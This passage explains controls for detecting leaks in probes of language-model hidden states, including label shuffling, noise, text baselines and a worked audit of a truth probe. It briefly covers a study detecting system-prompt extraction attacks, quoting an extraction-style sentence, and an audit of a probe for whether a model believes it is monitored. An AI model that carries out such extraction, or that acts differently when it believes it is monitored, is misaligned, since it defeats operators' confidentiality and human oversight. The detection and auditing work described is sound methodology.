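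A late shuffle is enough if no earlier step uses the labels. Braun takes advantage of this with a ridge regression probe, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Its held-out predictions are a matrix multiplied by the vector of labels, and the matrix depends only on the hidden states and the folds. Multiplying the same matrix by shuffled labels therefore gives exactly the predictions of a probe refitted to those labels, without retraining.

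Even an early shuffle can miss a leak if it assigns labels to related examples separately. In the earlier example of 100 facts in two wordings each, a probe on states with no information about truth scored 97% because the other wording of each held-out statement was in the training set. If the researcher shuffles all 200 labels individually, the two wordings of a fact no longer reliably share a label, and the score falls to 50%. Shuffling by fact, so that both wordings get the same label, keeps the score at 97% and reveals the leak.

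A control can also remove the real signal by drawing both groups from one class. Braun's protocol compares a benchmark with a reference set of texts that the model has not seen. As a check, Braun recommends splitting the reference set at random, treating one half as the suspect benchmark, and running the full protocol. Over 20 splits, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a truth probe, a researcher could split the 100 true statements into two groups of 50 and label one group "false".

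### Two permutation controls that rule out different things

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, try to detect prompts that attack a language model to extract its confidential instructions. They append a fixed sentence to the prompt, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and record the log-probability that the model gives each of its tokens. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt as an attack or harmless. With real labels, its AUROC was at least 0.94 in every setting. With shuffled labels, it was between 0.500 and 0.531. (They report whichever is larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so the figure can't fall below 0.5.)

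The features do not depend on the labels, so in this study shuffling the labels early or late would give the same result. The control rules out a fault in training or scoring that produces high scores for any labels, such as training on the held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues also take it to confirm that the classifier detects structure relevant to leakage, but the control would give the same result if the attacks only shared some wording.

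In another control, which is more informative about this, they replaced the sentence with an unrelated one, either "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together" or "The capital of France is Paris", and still got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.90. So attacks and harmless prompts differ in ways that affect the probabilities of almost any following text. The sentence about the system prompt still helps, since replacing it with the one about the weekend trip lowered AUROC by 0.178 on average on prompts where both the attack and the confidential text were new.

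In a study of image classifiers, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use labels much earlier. The labels indicate which of two architectures each network has. For each group of networks, they estimate how strongly small deformations of an image change the internal representation. They subtract one group's average sensitivity from the other's and keep the deformations with the most extreme differences. (They call these deformations "probes", but they are changes to images and not classifiers trained on hidden states.)

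Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani found that their chosen deformations separated the two groups by 1.10 on their scale when tested on new images and new networks. When they shuffled the group labels and repeated the subtraction and selection, the average separation was 0.03. They shuffled the labels before the step that uses them, so this control tests that step. It rules out the possibility that subtracting any two group averages and keeping the extremes would produce the result, but it doesn't show why the architectures differ.

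The average of 0.03 could also hide large separations in individual shuffles. Each group had only five networks for choosing the deformations, so every shuffled group has at least a 3–2 majority of one architecture. The difference computed from the shuffled groups therefore still contains at least a fifth of the real one, with either sign. Since the selection depends on the direction of the difference and not its size, even this remainder could produce a large separation, positive in some shuffles and negative in others, that cancels in the average. Researchers should therefore look at the whole distribution of shuffled scores. In this study, the real labels scored higher than the shuffled ones in all ten splits of the networks.

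### Why shuffling does not detect length

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal a leak through length, because length is a property of the example itself and shuffling breaks its link with the target. In the earlier example, where 90% of lies had 50 tokens and 90% of honest replies had 100, a probe that measured vector length got 90% right on pure noise. With shuffled labels, half of the replies of each length would count as lies, and the same probe would score 50%. The control also misses any other cue that the pipeline computes without labels, such as the template, the topic or a telltale word.

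To test one cue, the researcher can shuffle labels only among examples that share it. If labels move only between replies with the same number of tokens, 90% of the 50-token replies are still labeled as lies, and a probe that uses only length still scores 90%. A score of 90% on the real labels would then be no better than the score on the shuffled ones. This restricted shuffle works only for cues that the researcher has thought of. It also can't help if length completely determines the label, because all replies of the same length then have the same label and shuffling changes nothing.

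### Replacing the hidden states with noise

One control replaces every hidden state with random numbers, keeps the real labels, token counts, templates and folds, and runs the whole pipeline. Without a leak, the probe should score about 0.5. Because the token counts and templates keep their relation to the labels, this control can detect leaks through them that an ordinary shuffle misses.

The researcher has to replace the real states with noise before the first preprocessing step. If the researcher replaces each token's state and then averages, replies with more tokens get averages with smaller norms, as in the real pipeline. Replacing the averages themselves removes the effect of token count, so the control misses the leak. The noise should also have the same mean and covariance as the real states, because zero-mean noise lacks the shared component that lets a linear probe recover token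 count after scaling.

Gaussian noise would still miss leaks that depend on finer details of the states, such as exact zeros or rounded values. Shuffling the real values of each feature among the examples, as Hamdan and colleagues did, keeps those details. Neither control detects an answer contained in the text itself, because both destroy whatever the network computed from the text.

Noise can also show whether a researcher's error bars are right. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for attributes such as gender and race, and ran their full cross-validation on noise features. For a fixed probe, the AUROC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out examples has a standard deviation by chance of

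σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)].

An earlier version of Hai and Li's test averaged AUROC over five random ways of splitting the data and wrongly treated the five results as independent, even though all five used the same examples. This raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%. Using σ₀ without dividing it by √5 reduced the rate to between 6.7% and 10%. It was still too high because cross-validation made the scores 1.20 to 1.31 times as variable as the formula predicts, so they now use 1.4σ₀.

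For 100 true and 100 false statements, σ₀ is 0.041. If a researcher treats five splits as independent, an AUROC above 0.53 looks significant at the 5% level. With Hai and Li's correction, the AUROC has to exceed about 0.59.

### Probes given only the preprocessing statistics

A more direct test is to give the probe only the side information that a preprocessing step uses, such as the token count, the amount of padding, the vector's length before scaling or the group mean that the step subtracted. If this information is unrelated to the target, the probe should score about 50%. If the step subtracts class means, a probe given only the subtracted mean scores 100%. If the step subtracts template means, and 90% of the statements in one template and 10% in the other are true, the probe scores 90%.

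A high score shows that the preprocessing step has access to information about the label, but not that the probe uses it. The researcher can then train one probe on the statistic alone and another on the statistic together with the probe's input. If the second does no better, there is no evidence that the hidden states add anything. Conditional probing, by Hewitt and colleagues, is based on this idea.

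This control covers only the statistics the researcher lists and the relations the probe can represent. A linear probe on length, for instance, can miss a class that contains both very short and very long replies. The control also misses dimension selection before the split, because that step uses the held-out labels to decide which coordinates every example keeps and doesn't give each example a statistic of its own.

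### Text baselines, embeddings and untrained networks

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same text the language model receives, usually as counts of words or short character sequences, with the probe's labels and split. If the wording does not give away the target, the baseline scores at chance. It can detect format cues, telltale words and paraphrases that appear on both sides of the split. But it doesn't use the preprocessing pipeline, so it can't detect a leak there.

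The baseline also has to be strong enough, because a weak one makes a probe look better than it is. In Braun's simulations, the two sets of texts differed only in a surface property, so the test should have reported contamination about 5% of the time. One version of the test subtracted the control classifier's accuracy from the probe's. With 96 control features, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.652 and the test gave a false alarm in 3% of simulations. With 1,200 features, the classifier learned less from the same amount of data, so its accuracy fell to 0.570 and the false-alarm rate rose to 99%.

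A similar check is to run the probe on the network's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) reports that a sentiment probe on the small language model Gemma 3 1B was 100% accurate at the embeddings. None of the test adjectives were in the probe's training data, but positive adjectives already have similar embeddings, so the score doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

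Leung then made the target depend on both an adjective and a negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive. The probe's accuracy was 50% at the embeddings and rose to 100% by layer 8. An average of embeddings is a linear summary of the words, so a linear probe can't combine the adjective with the negation. This design can therefore also reveal a preprocessing step that combines them before the network does. For example, if a step multiplied coordinates together, the probe could score well at the embeddings too.

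An untrained-network control keeps the architecture and the pipeline but gives the network random weights. Its expected score may be above 0.5, since Garg notes that earlier studies found high probe accuracy even with random encoders. If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, training does not explain the score, but the wording, the architecture or a preprocessing leak could. A low score does not rule out a leak, because an untrained network may lack features that the leak depends on, such as the very large activations that trained models have at the first token.

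### Control tasks and selectivity

Braun credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with introducing control tasks, which use random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. In their version, each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means that the probe's ability to memorise is too limited to explain its accuracy on the real task.

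High selectivity does not rule out a cue in the text. Leung's first sentiment probe reached a selectivity of 0.73, even though the embeddings alone were enough to predict the label.

The selectivity of 0.73 is oddly high. Leung's control used shuffled training labels and should have scored about 50%, so even a perfect probe should have a selectivity of about 0.5. A value of 0.73 implies that the control scored only about 27%. This could happen if the experiment shuffled the training labels but scored the control on the real test labels. If positive and negative sentences form two tight clusters, a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels can make the probe label most of each cluster the same way, so a single run can score far above or below 50%. Shuffling the test labels as well, and averaging over many runs, avoids this.

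Selectivity can also make a leak look like an excellent result. In the example with class means, introducing random labels just before the probe gives a selectivity of 99.9% − 50% = 49.9 points, almost the maximum, but introducing them before the first step gives zero. Braun therefore requires researchers to rerun the whole pipeline for the control task.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg proposes reading a probe's score against two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple information O can reach, such as the wording or the length. The ceiling is the score that the network's full input I can reach. For a numerical target T, the floor is

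floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and the share that a probe recovers is

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one example, Garg re-examines published probes that predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's hidden states. For places around the world, a baseline using only short character sequences from the names reached an R² of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63 to 77% of the headroom above it. For places in New York City, the baseline scored 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The probes scored 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter one, so they provide no evidence of a map of the city beyond what can be predicted from borough names and numbers.

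The share depends on what information the researcher includes in the floor. Garg advises deciding what to include before looking at the probe's score and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors, each with more information than the last. The ceiling is often unknown. Garg set it to 1 for the place names, which can only lower the share, whereas underestimating the ceiling would inflate it.

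Baselines also have sampling error. Braun's protocol corrects the probe's scores with a baseline estimated from a split of the reference texts. When Braun repeated the split, the correction varied so much that including its uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the network's input can also expose a leak. The network computes its states from that input, so a probe that reads only those states can't beat this ceiling except by luck. A researcher can create a known ceiling by flipping a random 10% of the labels before the first preprocessing step. Even a probe that recovers the original labels perfectly should then agree with only 90% of the held-out labels, but a pipeline that subtracts class means according to the flipped labels would still score 99.9%.

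### Removing one step, or one part of the prompt

A researcher can also rerun the pipeline without one step. If the step only changes units, the score should hardly move. A large drop shows that the step matters but does not prove that it leaks. In the earlier example with topic offsets, skipping the subtraction of topic means would lower the score by 34 points, even though that step only makes a real signal easier to read.

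If two steps leak, removing either one may leave the score high because the other still supplies the answer. For example, if the score fell from 99.9% to 81% after dropping the class means, the selection leak would still be in place. It therefore also helps to start from the raw hidden states and add the steps one at a time. Removing steps also can't detect a leak in the prompt.

Removing part of the prompt can also reveal a leak. In an audit from August 2026, an experimenter trained a probe to detect whether a language model believes it is being monitored. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing one tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length hardly changed it. The experimenter concluded that the probe was tracking the text rather than the model's belief.

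The audit shows that the probe's success depended entirely on the tag. It doesn't settle whether the model formed a belief about monitoring, because the tag was also the model's only evidence that it was being monitored. A better test would express the same fact in different words and check whether the probe still responds.

The audit also included a positive control, a probe on a direction that earlier research had shown to influence whether a model refuses a request. This probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on text statistics, and it passed the audit's check for surface cues. Without a positive control, readers couldn't rule out that the audit rejected the monitoring probe only because it rejects every probe.

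### Scoring one new example without its label

The simplest check on many pipelines is to freeze every mean, scale, component and probe weight, then score one new statement without supplying its label or any other new statements. The code should run and give the statement the same score as it gets in a batch.

Code that subtracts class means fails this check because it needs the label. The check also finds steps that need a partner statement, scale each test set with its own statistics or depend on the padding of a batch. A leak from selection before the split shows up as lower accuracy on new statements, not as an error, so the researcher has to score many of them to detect it. These statements must not be used to fit the frozen statistics.

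This control doesn't detect anything that is legitimately available for a new example, such as its token count, template or wording. A probe that relies on those features will pass, and so will a pipeline that multiplies coordinates together.

### Which control detects which leak?

"Labels shuffled first" in this table means an unrestricted shuffle before the first step. Shuffling just before the probe would miss every leak listed.

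| Leak | Labels shuffled first | Noise for hidden states | Statistics only | Text only | Embeddings or untrained network | Step removed | New examples without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting class means from separate data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the code fails |
| Selecting dimensions by label before the split | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, accuracy falls |
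| Paraphrases on both sides of the split | Only if paraphrases keep a common label | No | No | Yes | Often | No | Yes, with new facts |
| Subtracting template means when templates predict the label | No | Yes, if the means come from separate data | Yes | Often | Often | Often | No |
| Token count revealed by pooling | No | Yes, if the noise comes before pooling | Yes | If it includes length | Often | Yes | No |
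| Answer stated in the text | No | No | No | Yes | Often | No | Only if the new text omits it |
| Computation inside a step | No | No | No | No | Often | Yes | No |

For embeddings and untrained networks, "often" means that the probe scores higher than expected. The researcher still has to find out whether a leak or a genuine cue caused the higher score.

### Auditing the 200-statement truth probe

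Suppose a researcher reports that a truth probe gets 36 of 40 held-out statements right. The full dataset has 200 statements, each about a different city. They use two templates, each with 50 true and 50 false statements. The researcher chose which layer to probe in advance. All results in this audit are illustrative.

The audit begins by listing what enters each step.

| Step | Inputs | Labels | Other examples | Side information |
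|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the language model | The statement's text | No | No | Wording |
| Average over tokens | The states of the statement's tokens | No | No | Token count |
| Subtract the template's mean | The average state; template means over all 200 statements | No | **Yes, including held-out ones** | Template |
| Keep 20 dimensions | The states and labels of all 200 statements | **Yes, including held-out ones** | **Yes, including held-out ones** | None |
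| Scale each dimension | Standard deviations over all 200 statements | No | **Yes, including held-out ones** | None |
| Train the probe | 160 training vectors and their labels | Training only | Training only | None |

The selection of 20 dimensions is the most serious concern because it uses the held-out labels. The researcher can test for this leak by shuffling the labels before the selection, within each template so that the classes stay balanced there. Testing for leaks through the token count and the wording requires a length-only probe, a run with noise in place of the token states, and a text-only baseline. The template needs no separate probe because half of the statements in each template are true.

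The researcher shuffles the labels 999 times, each time rerunning everything from the template means onwards. The average accuracy is 81%, and the probe gets at least 36 statements right in 114 of the runs. The p-value is (1 + 114)/1,000 = 0.115, so the result fails the test. If the researcher had shuffled the labels after the selection, the average would have been 50%, no run would have reached 36, and the p-value would have been 0.001.

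So the original 36 out of 40 is not good evidence that the hidden states encode truth. The failure doesn't show that they lack this information either, since a real signal could be present alongside the leak. The researcher has to repair the pipeline and test again.

**A passing result.** The researcher now estimates the template means, selects the dimensions and computes the scales using only the 160 training statements. The probe gets 35 of the 40 held-out statements right. In 999 shuffled runs of the repaired pipeline, the average is 50% and the best run gets 30 right, so the p-value is 0.001. The other controls give the following results:

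- With noise in place of the token states, the probe gets 21 of 40 right.
- With only the token count, it gets 22 of 40 right.
- The text-only baseline gets 19 of 40 right.
- With frozen statistics and no labels, the probe gets 85 of 100 new city statements right, scored one at a time.

These results support the claim that a linear probe can use the hidden states to separate true from false statements about new cities. The token count cannot explain the score by itself. But the length-only probe's score of 22 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69%, so the count could still be a moderately useful cue. The researcher could narrow the interval by cross-validating that probe on all 200 statements.

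Hai and Li similarly point out that a null result may mean only that the sample was too small. With 40 held-out statements, σ₀ is 0.092, so a control tested at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a leak only if the leak raises AUROC to about 0.73. With 200 held-out statements and a fixed probe, a leak that raises AUROC to about 0.60 would be enough for the same chance of detection.

Passing the audit also doesn't show that the probe detects truth in general. If the data has no negated sentences, the probe may only detect whether the city and country match, as in the four-group example.

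### What a paper should report about its preprocessing

Readers can repeat an audit like this only if the paper describes more than the probe and its score. The report should include:

- every step in order, with all its inputs, including labels, group names, partner statements and token masks;
- which examples each mean, scale, component and selection came from, and how related examples were assigned to folds;
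- how many layers, token positions and settings the researcher tried, and which data decided between them;
- where in the pipeline the researcher shuffled the labels, whether related examples kept a common label, and the distribution of the shuffled scores;
- the probe's score on the raw hidden states, and the effect of adding each step;
- the floor, the information it uses and, where possible, an estimate of the ceiling.

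Researchers should also release the raw hidden states or the code to regenerate them, so that others are not left with only normalised values, as happened with the cancer microbiome data.
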